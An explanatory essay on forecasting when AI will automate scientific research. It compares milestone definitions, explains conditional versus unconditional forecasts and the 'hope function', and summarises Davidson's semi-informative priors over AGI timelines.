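# When AI Will Automate Scientific Research, Given That It Eventually Does

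## What would it mean for AI to automate research?

Automating research means having AI systems do the work that scientists and engineers do now: choosing problems, writing code, designing and running experiments, and interpreting the results. In *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?* (2021), Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, asked when someone would guess this kind of AI will arrive if they assumed it was in some sense inevitable and used a few different methods of analysis. He treated whether that guess is too wild to believe as a separate question.

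Karnofsky coined the term PASTA (Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement) for AI systems that can do essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. PASTA could be a single system, but he thought it was more likely to be a collection of many kinds of AI, each with its own purpose and source of revenue, whose combined abilities grow until some set of them can do everything in research that once required a person. PASTA's date is when that set is complete, though some critics doubt that such a gradual change would have a date at all.

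Karnofsky chose a new term partly to avoid "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), which people define in too many ways for it to be useful in forecasting. OpenAI, for instance, defines it in terms of outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, but people can disagree about what counts as "most" and "valuable". He also thought generality was irrelevant. New ideas are scarce because the human minds that produce them are scarce, and an AI that could do research would remove that limit even if it could do little else.

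Karnofsky called PASTA inevitable as long as society and computing continue to advance. He reasoned that human brains are numerous and need no rare materials, so it should be possible at some point to build something that replicates their key functions. He did not expect the approach of PASTA to be obvious, because no yearly statistic tracks how close AI is to transforming the world. He compared this to heating a pan of water. There are no bubbles at 150°F, but someone who has watched the temperature climb from 70°F and knows that water boils at 212°F can predict that they will appear.

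A forecast of when AI will automate research needs a measured trend, such as growth in computing power, and a milestone defined well enough to recognise. Forecasters have chosen several quite different milestones.

### The milestones that forecasters date

The narrowest of them concerns only programming. The *AI Futures Model* (2025), a mathematical model by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, defines an Automated Coder (AC) as an AI that can replace the entire coding staff of a leading AI company. An AI would qualify if, placed in such a company today with no human coders and 5% of the company's computing power, it could keep the work going as fast as human coders would without AI. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project restated the idea to mean that the leading company would rather fire its software engineers than give up AI for coding.

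Besides writing code, AI researchers have to decide which experiments are worth running and learn the right things from them, a skill that the group calls research taste. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) must do this as well as a staff whose members all match the company's best researcher, using 1% of the company's computing power. It must also qualify as an Automated Coder. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes this milestone as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI.

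The AC and SAR tests both compare AI working without people to people working without AI, but in real AI companies, people and AI work together. A company's AI could therefore pass the SAR test even if the company would still lose something by dismissing its staff. However, the AI Futures Project also describes a SAR as making all human researchers obsolete.

*Six milestones for AI automation* (Ajeya Cotra, 2026) starts from the mixed team instead. Cotra also wrote the 2020 "biological anchors" report, the one Karnofsky relied on most. Her milestones rest on a thought experiment about how far output in a sector would fall if every human stopped working in it. Throughout history, the answer for every major sector has been 100%. Farms, for example, still need people even when they have tractors and combine harvesters.

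She uses *adequacy* for the moment when the loss first drops below 100%. Machines can then keep the sector going on their own, however badly. At *parity*, removing the AIs would slow progress more than removing all the humans. At *supremacy*, output would rise if the humans left. Chess reached that point long ago, and a human partner now only hinders a chess computer. Cotra defines six milestones by applying the three thresholds to both AI research and AI production, which for her covers everything from chip factories to power plants.

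The losses from removing humans and from removing machines need not add up to 100%, because each makes the other more productive. Modern farms would lose well over 90% of their yield without machinery and all of it without people. A little notation helps here. Let $T$ be the rate of progress with people and AIs together, $A$ the rate with AIs alone, and $H$ the rate with people alone. Then:

- adequacy means $A > 0$;
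- parity means $A > H$;
- supremacy means $A > T$.

Cotra counts AI research and development (R&D) as fully automated if firing all the technical staff of the leading AI company would slow its progress on relevant benchmarks (standard tests of AI ability) by less than 25%. In the notation above, this means $A > 0.75\,T$. The definition falls between parity and supremacy, and Cotra places it somewhat beyond parity. She admits that the 25% is fairly arbitrary.

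A company can pass parity and still be far from full automation in Cotra's sense. With made-up rates of $T = 10$, $H = 2$ and $A = 4$, its AIs alone would achieve twice what its people alone would, yet firing the people would cut its progress by 60%. The Automated Coder test resembles parity but covers only coding, so an announcement that AI "can replace the programmers" would not show whether AI R&D had reached her threshold.

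No company would willingly run any of these tests. Cotra points out that adequacy in particular will probably pass unnoticed, because nobody would hand research over to AIs that could only just keep it moving. In April 2026 she thought that AI agents left to themselves would get stuck and AI research would halt within weeks, but she would not have been very surprised to learn that they were already adequate. People who say that a milestone has passed will usually be inferring it from indirect evidence.

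Her warning about definitions applies most strongly to forecasters who expect powerful AI soon. She argues that when someone expects to wait only a few years, a change of definition can easily double or triple their median forecast. For example, a person who expects parity in two years, and supremacy two years after that, doubles the wait by switching from parity to supremacy. For someone who expected to wait forty years, as many people did in 2021, the same two-year difference would have mattered little.

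Other milestones cover more than AI research. Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), another term from the AI Futures Project, can match or beat the best human specialists in almost every kind of mental work. To pass the group's test, an AI given the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare must be able to fully automate 95% of the jobs that people in the United States do remotely. Because there may be too few chips to automate all these jobs at once, the AI only has to be able to automate any tenth of them at a time, using half the country's AI computing power.

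TED-AI is broader than PASTA in one way and possibly narrower in another. A TED-AI could do a tax lawyer's job, which PASTA's definition does not include. But remote jobs do not include handling cell cultures or repairing a telescope, and somebody or something has to do such work for science to speed up. The milestones run roughly from narrow to broad, but they may not arrive in that order. The gap between AI research, most of which happens on computers, and science as a whole is especially easy to overlook when a headline calls both "automated research".

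The broadest definitions come from surveys of AI researchers. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the survey that Karnofsky used, defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Karnofsky took this to include PASTA, since "every task" presumably includes the tasks that advance science. If so, PASTA would come no later than HLMI and could come well before it.

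Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, kept the definition of HLMI and told respondents to think of "feasibility, not adoption", meaning when machines could do the work, whether or not any employer had bought them. They asked other respondents about full automation of labour, the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The two milestones look almost identical, yet respondents put them decades apart. Grace and colleagues could not establish why, but the wording and order of the questions may account for much of the gap.

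The AI Futures Project has made a similar choice about feasibility. Since August 2026, its forecasts have assumed that AI advances as fast as is technically possible, with no government or company deliberately slowing it down. Its forecast dates therefore depend on a political assumption that isn't apparent from the names of its milestones.

| Milestone | Test, in brief | Used by |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | The leading AI company would rather lose its software engineers than AI for coding | AI Futures Project |
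| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | A company would rather have automated researchers alone than the best human researchers without AI | Lifland and colleagues |
| Full automation of AI R&D | Firing all technical staff would slow the leading company's progress by less than 25% | Cotra |
| TED-AI | AI matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks and could automate 95% of US remote jobs | AI Futures Project |
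| PASTA | AI can do essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology | Karnofsky |
| High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than workers | Grace and colleagues |
| Full automation of labour | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than workers | Grace and colleagues |

### How forecasters express a date

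Most serious forecasters give a probability distribution over dates rather than a single year. For each year, the distribution gives the chance that the milestone will have arrived by then. The median is the year when that chance reaches 50%; Karnofsky's median for PASTA, for example, was about 2060. The 10th and 90th percentiles are the years when it reaches 10% and 90%. Two people can share a median and still disagree widely about the 90th percentile, so a median alone leaves out much of what a forecaster believes.

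Survey researchers have to build such distributions from a few answers per person. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents for the years by which they would give a milestone a 10%, 50% and 90% chance, and asked others for the chance of reaching it by three fixed years. They fitted a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, through each person's three points and then averaged the curves. The survey's median is the year at which the averaged curve crosses 50%, which may not be the year the middle respondent would have named.

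### What they measure along the way

Training compute is the amount of calculation used to train an AI model. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less of it, so forecasters also use effective compute, which counts efficiency gains as extra calculation. If a new method reaches the same capability with half the training compute, a given amount of training compute provides twice as much effective compute. The AI Futures Project notes that deciding what counts as "the same capability" requires a separate measure of capability.

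One such measure is the time horizon, which METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, uses to track progress. It is the length of task that an AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by the time a skilled person would need, not the AI's running time. The horizon depends heavily on the success rate required. METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of about 4 hours and 49 minutes at 50% success, but only 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

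Uplift is the factor by which AI assistance speeds up a person's or team's work. With an uplift of 2, a two-day job takes one day. In its May survey of AI use, METR (2026) asked separately about the increase in speed and the increase in the value of what people produce. These can differ, because doing a trivial task ten times as fast doesn't make a person's working day ten times as valuable.

The pace multiplier is the speed of overall AI progress divided by its historical speed, and it can be far smaller than the productivity gains that individual workers report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides an example. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), employees using Anthropic's most capable internal model said on average that they were around 12 times as productive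 as they would be without AI, while the company's models were improving roughly twice as fast as before. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR regarded the employees' answers as very weak evidence, because people had given them with little effort in informal polls and because a faster individual does not make an equally faster company. The doubling is also uncertain, and METR allows for anything between 1.3 and 3 times.

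Part of the difference would remain even if every employee had answered accurately. Researchers who write code faster still have to wait for experiments, and faster coding doesn't add the computing power those experiments need. This is why Lifland and colleagues consider a 1.7-fold acceleration of overall progress a much bigger change than making employees 1.7 times as productive. The meaning of "uplift" also varies between sources. The AI Futures Project applies it to software research as a whole, a quantity it previously called the "progress multiplier", so readers comparing two uplift figures need to check whether they refer to one programmer's work or a company's whole research programme.

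## How does asking when differ from asking whether?

The probability someone gives that AI will automate research by 2060 depends on how likely they think automation is to happen at all and how soon they think it would come if it did. Two people could both answer 40% for different reasons. One is certain that automation will come but expects a long wait. The other thinks it will probably never come, but that if it does, it will almost certainly come before 2060. They would give very different answers to Karnofsky's question, which assumes that automation will happen.

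### Splitting a forecast into two parts

A short formula keeps the two beliefs apart:

$$F(t) = p \times G(t)$$

Here $p$, the probability of eventual occurrence, is the chance that the milestone ever arrives. The conditional date distribution $G(t)$ gives the chance that it arrives by date $t$, given that it arrives at some time. The unconditional distribution $F(t)$ gives the chance that it arrives by date $t$ without assuming that it ever does. The formula follows from the definition of conditional probability, because a milestone that arrives by 2060 must also be one that arrives at some time. As $t$ increases, $G$ approaches 100%, while $F$ levels off at $p$.

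In this notation, the person who is certain of automation has $p = 1$ and $G(2060) = 0.4$, while the doubter has $p$ of about 0.4 and $G(2060)$ close to 1.

If $p$ is below 1, the conditional median is earlier than the unconditional median. The conditional median is the date when $G$ reaches 50%, while the unconditional median is the date when $F$ reaches 50%, which happens when $G$ reaches $0.5/p$, a value above 50%. For a forecaster with $p = 0.9$, the unconditional median is at the 56th percentile of the conditional distribution. With $p = 0.6$, it is at the 83rd percentile.

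If $p$ is below one half, $F$ never reaches 50%, so there is no unconditional median. A person with $p = 0.4$ can say without contradiction that AI will probably never automate research, but that if it does, it will be around 2045.

The two distributions are easy to mix up. In 2011, a commenter in the online discussion *An inflection point for probability estimates of the AI takeoff?* wanted a curve for when AI would arrive if it was possible, and centred it on 2050, the median from a survey. The commenter then noticed that the survey's respondents seemed to have given unconditional probabilities. Since the commenter put the chance that AI was possible at 90%, 2050 should have been the curve's 56th percentile, with the centre earlier.

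Karnofsky's question was conditional, but his published odds were for PASTA arriving by a given date. He gave it more than a 10% chance by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. He called PASTA "in a sense" inevitable, but acknowledged in a footnote that the answer to his question might be "Never". The remaining third therefore covers both arrival after 2100 and no arrival, and he didn't say how he would divide it.

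His figures still limit what his conditional median could be. If the whole remaining third meant "after 2100", $p$ would be 1 and the conditional median would be 2060, the same as the unconditional one. If it all meant "never", $p$ would be two-thirds and the conditional median would be the date when $F$ reaches one-third, which is about 2050 on a straight line between his figures for 2036 and 2060. So his doubts about whether PASTA will ever arrive could make his conditional median at most about ten years earlier.

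Medical statisticians have a standard way to handle the same problem in survival analysis, the study of how long it takes for an event such as a death or a relapse to happen. The simplest methods assume that every patient would eventually relapse, but some cancer patients are cured and never do. A *cure model* therefore estimates both the share of patients who will relapse and how long those patients take to do so, which correspond to $p$ and $G$. Doctors want separate estimates because one treatment might cure more people while another only delays their relapses, and the results could look the same after two years.

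Statisticians can estimate the cured share if they follow many patients until relapses have mostly stopped. With a short follow-up, they can't easily tell a cured patient from one who will relapse late. AI forecasters have only one history to observe, and the event hasn't happened in it yet, so they have to argue for a value of $p$ because they can't get it by counting cases.

### A survey that asked both questions

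Some forecasters have answered "whether" and "when" separately. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked a panel of AI experts how likely it was that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and in which year they expected this to happen if it did. AGI here meant a commercially available AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

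The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. On the condition that it did, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying each conditional chance by 80% gives the overall chance:

| Date | Chance, if AGI comes before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| By 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| By 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| By 2065 | 75% | 60% |
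| Before 2100 | 100% | 80% |

So the experts' answers imply a chance of about 40% by 2050, not 50%. Readers can easily make this mistake because the institute's heading for the result gives 2050 as the median forecast and leaves out the condition. The overall chance reaches 50% at the 62.5th percentile of the conditional distribution, since $0.5/0.8 = 0.625$, which is halfway between the 50th percentile, in 2050, and the 75th, in 2065. If probability builds up evenly between those years, the unconditional median falls in about 2057.

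These products are only approximate, because the 80% and the 2050 are medians of answers to separate questions, and the two median answers may come from different experts.

A hypothetical panel of three people shows how much this can matter. Suppose they put the chance of AGI arriving before 2100 at 90%, 80% and 40%, and the chance of it arriving by 2050, if it does arrive before 2100, at 30%, 80% and 50%. The median answers are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But their individual overall chances of AGI by 2050 are 27%, 64% and 20%, with a median of 27%. If the first and third people swapped their answers about 2050, the published medians would stay the same, but the median overall chance would rise to 45%.

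To avoid this problem, an analyst has to combine each person's answers before taking the median, which requires the individual responses. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* uses individual responses from Grace and colleagues' survey and plots the range covered by the middle half of the respondents' individual curves.

The cutoff at 2100 also makes the institute's conditional dates earlier than the answers to Karnofsky's question would be. An expert who expects AGI in 2130 counts towards the 20% in this survey, along with those who think it will never come. Excluding these late dates makes the median of the remaining dates earlier. The chance of arrival by $t$ is $F(t)/F(2100)$ given arrival before 2100, and $F(t)/p$ given arrival at any time. The second fraction is smaller whenever AGI has some chance of arriving after 2100.

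The size of the difference depends on how the experts would divide the remaining 20% between AGI arriving after the cutoff and never arriving. If they split it evenly, $p$ would be 90%, and the median date given that AGI ever comes would be about 2054, when the overall chance reaches 45%. If they were sure that AGI would come eventually, the median would be about 2057. So the cutoff makes the median at most about seven years earlier.

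Separating whether from when also helps in comparing surveys. In 2022 the institute ran a tournament in which superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction, estimated the unconditional chance of AGI by several dates. Hadshar, writing with the institute, reported their estimates as 1% by 2030, 20.5% by 2050 and 74.8% by 2100. Dividing 20.5 by 74.8 gives a 27% chance that AGI will come by 2050 if it comes by 2100.

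The superforecasters on the 2026 panel gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100, with a median date of 2047 if it did. The chance of AGI this century is almost the same in both surveys, but the chance that it arrives by 2050, if it arrives before 2100, rose from 27% to more than 50%. The groups and questions were not identical, so the rise may not be purely a change of mind.

### Conditions that forecasts carry

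A forecast of when AI will automate research can depend on at least four conditions:

- that it ever happens;
- that it happens before a cutoff;
- that no catastrophe or disruption intervenes;
- that development goes as fast as is technically feasible.

Forecasters often mention their conditions only once, and people who quote the dates tend to drop them. Karnofsky's question is conditional on PASTA ever happening, but his published odds are not. The Forecasting Research Institute's median of 2050 is conditional on the milestone happening by 2100. Both conditions concern the milestone itself, so a reader can remove either one by multiplying the forecast's probabilities by the chance that the condition holds.

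Conditions about the state of the world are harder to remove. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), one of the research papers behind the *AI 2027* scenario, estimates when an AI company will have a superhuman coder, meaning an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer does, but much faster and more cheaply. The paper assumes no large-scale catastrophe such as a pandemic or nuclear war, no slowdown imposed by governments or the companies themselves, and no serious disruption of supply chains. Lifland's median was 2030 and Jurkovic's was 2028. Three professional forecasters they consulted from the company FutureSearch had a combined median of 2033.

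It's not entirely clear which outside events those medians exclude. Lifland's two mathematical models gave medians of 2027 and 2028. His "all-things-considered" median was 2030, to allow for influences outside the models, including geopolitics and macroeconomics. But the paper's opening assumption had already excluded war and government slowdowns, which are geopolitical events. A reader who adds the risk of a war over computer chips to the 2030 figure may therefore count some of that risk twice.

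Even when the assumption is clear, removing it takes more than one multiplication. Disruption would usually delay AI rather than rule it out, so the forecaster needs a distribution for the disrupted world as well. If $q$ is the chance that no disruption occurs, then:

$$F(t) = q \times F(t \mid \text{no disruption}) + (1-q) \times F(t \mid \text{disruption})$$

Suppose someone thinks disruption has a 30% chance of happening, and gives a milestone a 60% chance by 2035 without disruption and a 20% chance with it. The overall chance by 2035 is $0.7 \times 0.6 + 0.3 \times 0.2$, or 48%. The median date is therefore before 2035 assuming no disruption, but after 2035 once the risk of disruption is included. A forecast that gives only the 60% leaves out both the 30% risk and the estimate of how much disruption would lower the chance.

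The AI Futures Project's forecasts carry another condition of this kind. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) each forecast when an Automated Coder would arrive, "conditional on going as fast as is technically feasible". Kokotajlo's median was November 2027, Halstead's January 2029 and Lifland's January 2030. Any deliberate slowdown would make the actual date later, so each forecaster's unconditional median should be no earlier than the one he published.

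This condition also affects how people can check the forecasts later. If companies stop their largest training runs for a year and no Automated Coder exists at the end of 2027, that would not by itself show that Kokotajlo's median was wrong, because his forecast assumed no such pause. Someone would have to estimate what would have happened without it.

Published percentiles can also show how likely a forecaster thinks the milestone is to ever arrive. Lifland's 90th percentile for an Automated Coder was October 2070. If he counted the possibility that it never arrives, $F$ reaches 90% by that date, so $p$ must be at least 0.9. In that case, he thinks an Automated Coder is at least 90% likely to arrive eventually if development goes at full speed. If he instead left out the cases in which it never arrives, we can't infer $p$ from the 2070 date.

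Comparing forecasts by their medians alone is therefore risky. Kokotajlo's median of November 2027 is more than two decades earlier than the Forecasting Research Institute panel's median of 2050. Part of the gap comes from the milestones, since replacing a company's programmers is a far narrower achievement than outperforming professionals in every non-physical occupation. Part comes from the conditions, because Kokotajlo assumed AI development would proceed at full speed and the panel assumed its milestone would arrive before 2100. Only the rest is disagreement about how quickly AI is improving.

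### What a year without the event teaches

Each year that passes without the milestone is evidence about both whether it will happen and when. *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (Falk, Lipson and Konold, 1994) studies this kind of evidence using everyday searches. In one problem, a person is looking for a letter that has an 80% chance of being in a desk with eight drawers. If it is in the desk, it is equally likely to be in any of the drawers. The person opens the drawers one at a time and finds nothing.

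We can treat the problem as ten equally likely places: the eight drawers, plus two places outside the desk that stand for the other 20%. After four empty drawers, six places remain, four of them in the desk. The chance that the letter is in the desk has fallen from 80% to four in six, or 67%. But the chance that it is in the next drawer has risen from one in ten to one in six. After seven empty drawers, only the last drawer and the two outside places remain, so both chances are one in three.

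Falk and her co-authors call these two quantities long-term hope and short-term hope. For a search through $n$ equally likely places with a starting probability $p$, their values after $i$ failures are:

$$\text{long-term hope} = \frac{p(n-i)}{n-pi} \qquad \text{short-term hope} = \frac{p}{n-pi}$$

The essayist Gwern applied the idea to AI in *Charity is not about Helping*. His example starts with a 90% chance that AI is possible. It assumes that if AI is possible, it will arrive between 2000 and 2100, with every year equally likely.

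The 100 years share a probability of 90%, so each year holds 0.9%. The 10% chance of "never" is then worth about 11 more years of the same size, which makes 111 in all. After 20 empty years, about 91 remain, and 80 of them are real years in which AI could arrive. The chance that it ever arrives has fallen from 90% to 80/91, or about 88%. Meanwhile the chance that it arrives in the next decade has risen from 10/111 to 10/91, which is from 9% to about 11%. Continuing the calculation gives:

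| Empty years so far | Chance that AI ever arrives | Chance that it arrives in the next decade |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% |
| 20 | 88% | 11% |
| 50 | 82% | 16% |
| 80 | 64% | 32% |
| 90 | 47% | 47% |
| 100 | 0% | 0% |

In Gwern's calculation, half a century without AI lowers the chance that it will ever arrive by only eight percentage points. Most of that drop comes in the last 20 years, when few possible dates remain. Gwern was responding to critics who thought AI enthusiasts were ignoring the evidence, since many of the enthusiasts' proposed dates had passed without AI. His answer defends people who spread their expectations over a long period, but not those who were confident that AI would arrive by 1990.

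The expected date also moves. The conditional median starts at year 50. If 20 years pass without the event, the remaining possibilities run from year 20 to year 100, so the median moves to year 60, even though the forecaster has changed no assumptions. The remaining wait has shrunk from 50 years to 40. A forecaster whose median slips as time passes may therefore be reasoning correctly. In this example, a slip of more than six months per year would mean that something else had changed.

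These results depend on spreading the probability evenly. In the discussion thread from 2011, commenters tried other shapes, all starting from the same 90% chance that AI is possible. With a bell curve centred on 2050 and a standard deviation of ten years, that chance would still be 82% if AI hadn't arrived by 2050. It would fall to 17% if AI still hadn't arrived by 2070, and to about 1% by 2080. The bell curve puts nearly all its probability within 20 years of 2050, so very little is left after 2070.

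A curve with the same chance of success each year gives very different results. If the average wait would be 50 years assuming AI is possible, then the chance that it is possible falls slowly as years pass without success, to 77% by 2050 and 55% by 2099. The chance that AI arrives within the next decade also falls, from 16% in 2000 to 14% in 2050. This happens because the curve has no end date for the forecaster to approach, and each year of failure makes it more likely that AI is impossible.

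Survival analysts have a name for the chance per unit of time that an event happens now, given that it hasn't happened yet: the hazard rate. If $g(t)$ is the slope of $G(t)$, the hazard is:

$$h(t) = \frac{p\,g(t)}{1 - p\,G(t)}$$

The denominator shrinks over time, which tends to raise the hazard. If every year is equally likely, the numerator stays the same and the hazard rises. If the yearly chance of success is constant given that the AI is possible, the numerator shrinks faster than the denominator and the hazard falls. So the shape of $G$ determines whether people should become more or less alert after a decade of waiting, and they can't tell which shape is right just from the fact that nothing has happened.

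People with narrow forecasts have to change their minds soonest if automation doesn't arrive. Kokotajlo's 90th percentile for an Automated Coder was April 2030, if development goes at full speed. Suppose, for illustration, that 2 points of the remaining 10% were for "never". If April 2030 passed without an Automated Coder and nobody had slowed development, those 2 points would be a fifth of the remaining probability, so his chance of "never" would have risen from 2% to 20% in under four years. Lifland's 90th percentile is four decades later, so the same delay would change his forecast much less.

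Someone who starts at 100% is at the other extreme. Falk and her co-authors illustrate this with a story in which Sherlock Holmes is sure that one of six plaster busts contains a pearl. His confidence that the pearl exists never drops as he smashes one bust after another without finding it, and by the last bust he is certain to find it. Similarly, a person who treats PASTA as strictly inevitable can learn from a decade without it only that it will come later, not that it might never come.

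Most people find this kind of reasoning difficult. When Falk and her co-authors gave the desk problem and a similar one about waiting for a bus to 61 students, only 12 saw that long-term hope should fall while short-term hope rises. None of them calculated the right numbers. In 43 of the 122 answers, students kept the chance that the letter was in the desk, or that the bus would come, at its original value. In another 38, they did the same with the chance for each drawer or five-minute interval.

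Both errors are easy to make about AI. Someone who keeps the chance of eventual success at 90% through 90 years without success would give the final decade a 90% chance, when the right answer is 47%. Someone who instead keeps the chance for each decade at 9% would subtract 9 points for every decade without success. After 50 years they would put the chance of eventual success at 45%, when the right answer is 82%. Students did better when Falk and colleagues replaced the places outside the desk with two locked drawers. A third of a new group of 54 got the numbers right, but nobody in the group could solve the bus problem that followed.

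The hope function is also a limited guide to AI because it treats every year without success as identical, like another empty drawer. AI researchers learn a great deal even in years when they don't reach the milestone. Two commenters in the *An inflection point for probability estimates of the AI takeoff?* thread considered more than the time elapsed. One expected never to lower their estimate as long as progress continued without revealing huge new barriers. The other thought that if 50 years went by without human-like AI, and no general collapse had held back technology, it would be time to take seriously the physicist Roger Penrose's doubts about machine minds.

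Coefficient Giving's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* nevertheless shows how much can be forecast from little more than the amount of work put into AI research and the fact that this work had not produced AGI by the end of 2020.

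## What can past research efforts alone say about the date?

Tom Davidson wrote the report on semi-informative priors in 2021 for Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, the year AI research began as a field with a workshop at Dartmouth College. Each year this person learns how many people work on AI, how much computing power they use, and whether anyone has built AGI, but nothing else about what AI systems can do. Davidson asked what probability this person could reasonably give to AGI arriving by a particular year.

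A prior is a probability someone assigns before looking at a body of evidence. This one is "semi-informative" because it is based on background knowledge, such as how long other ambitious research projects took, but not on how AI works. AGI here means one or more programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. That is broader than PASTA, but Davidson warned that his judgements were too rough for small changes in the definition to affect them.

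### Laplace's rule of succession

Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if they know only that it has risen on each of the past $N$ days. He assumed that the sun has the same unknown chance of rising every day, and that all values of that chance between 0 and 1 are equally likely at the outset. His answer, the rule of succession, is $(N+1)/(N+2)$, which gives 80% after three sunrises. This is the share of successes after adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record.

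In the case of AGI, each year of research is a trial and every trial so far has failed. After $n$ failures, the chance of success in the next year is $1/(n+2)$. By the end of 2020 there had been 64 failures, which makes the chance for 2021 one in 66. The chance of failing in all 16 years up to the end of 2036 is

$$\frac{65}{66} \times \frac{66}{67} \times \dots \times \frac{80}{81} = \frac{65}{81} \approx 80\%$$

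so the chance of AGI by then is about 20%.

Laplace's rule gives too high a chance of success when there are no failures yet. Someone using it in 1956 would have put the chance of AGI at 50% within a year and 91% within ten. Counting months instead of years would have raised the ten-year figure to 99%. People in 1956 already had good reason to think that ambitious projects rarely succeed in their first year. The rule doesn't account for this, so its odds are still too high after 64 failures.

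### Choosing the first-trial probability

Davidson's remedy was to choose the chance of success in the first year directly. If this *first-trial probability* is $1/N$, the chance of success in the next year after $n$ failures is

$$\frac{1}{N + n/v}$$

Here $v$, the number of "virtual successes", controls how quickly failures lower the estimated chance of success. Laplace's rule is the case $N=2$, $v=1$. Davidson kept $v$ at 1 for most purposes and thought 0.5 was also reasonable. With a first-trial probability of 1/100, fifty failures lower the yearly chance to 1/150 if $v$ is 1, but to 1/600 if $v$ is 0.1. He found the drop to 1/600 much too large, because fifty failures are not very surprising when each year has a 1% chance of success.

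When $v$ is 1, the chance of success within the next $m$ years is $m/(N+n+m-1)$. With a first-trial probability of 1/300 and the 70 years without AGI from 1956 to the end of 2026, the chance is 1/370, or 0.27%, for 2027 and 10/379, or about 2.6%, for the next ten years. The ten-year chance in 1956 was only 3.2%, so seventy years of failure have lowered it little, because a first-trial probability of 1/300 already implied that success would probably take centuries.

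The median date moves much more. In 1956 it was 2255, which was 299 years away. After 70 years without success it is 2395, which is 369 years away. Each year without success moves the median two years later.

Nearly everything therefore depends on the first-trial probability. Davidson estimated it from four reference classes, which are groups of cases that resemble AGI in some respect:

| Reference class | First-trial probability it suggests | How informative Davidson found it |
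|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technology that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Above 1/3000; cautious estimate 1/300, optimistic estimate 1/50 | Most |
| High-impact technologies that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, perhaps below 1/300 | Weakly |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least |

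For the first class he listed 11 major advances, which took a median of 75 years. Since a list of successes leaves out the fields that failed, his cautious estimate gives AGI only a 25% chance in its first century. The second class keeps the method from giving every ambitious project such high odds that it predicts far too many breakthroughs each decade. The mathematical conjectures have the best data, collected by AI Impacts, but proving a theorem is not much like building AGI.

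Davidson settled on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 in the middle. He called all four arguments fairly weak and thought others could reasonably differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more. His range gives a 1.5% to 8.9% chance of AGI by 2036, with 4.2% at 1/300.

Reviewers suggested other reference classes, including ancient ambitions such as immortality and turning lead into gold. Putting AGI in that group gives much lower odds. Davidson kept it out because most experts think AGI is feasible in principle, and because humans show that general intelligence can exist. But these are claims about AGI itself, and no count of past projects can establish them.

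### What counts as a trial, and since when

The start date has a modest effect on the forecast. Davidson considered 2000, roughly when $1 billion could first buy computing power comparable to a human brain's. Moving the start from 1956 to 2000 raises the chance of success by 2036 from 4.2% to 4.8% if the first-trial probability is 1/300, and from 8.9% to 12% if it is 1/100. The increase is larger at 1/100 because failures reduce a higher initial estimate more, so leaving out those before 2000 makes a bigger difference.

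People have arguably tried to automate their work since 5000 BC, but technology changed far more slowly in the ancient world, which is a reason to count ancient years for less than modern ones. Counting every year since 5000 BC as a full trial would put the chance by 2036 at only about 0.2%. When Davidson instead weighted each year by population, economic growth or technological progress, the years from 5000 BC to 1956 amounted to between 139 and 220 modern ones, and the chance at 1/300 rose back to about 3%.

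Counting calendar years also ignores how much research is done in each one. Davidson therefore tried counting each 1% increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI as a trial. He used percentages because he didn't know even the order of magnitude of the effort AGI would need. The number of AI papers had grown by about 11% a year over two decades, while the effective number of American researchers in all fields had grown by 4.3% a year since 1930. If the number of AI researchers grew about as fast as the number of papers, a year of AI work contains about two and a half times as many trials as a year in a typical field. This raised his central estimate for 2036 from 4% to 8%.

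His last version counted each 1% increase in the largest amount of computation anyone had used to develop an AI system. To set the odds, he had to decide how much computation to treat as equivalent to a given amount of research. OpenAI had found that better algorithms cut the computation needed for one image-recognition test 44-fold in seven years. Total researcher-years roughly doubled over the same period. Since 44 is about five and a half doublings, he treated one doubling of research as equivalent to about five doublings of computation. He also used estimates of the computation in a human lifetime and in evolution, which he admitted went somewhat beyond the spirit of the exercise.

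| Trials counted in | Low | Central | High | High, with a late start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| Researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| Computation | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

*Chance of AGI by the end of 2036, given none by the end of 2020.*

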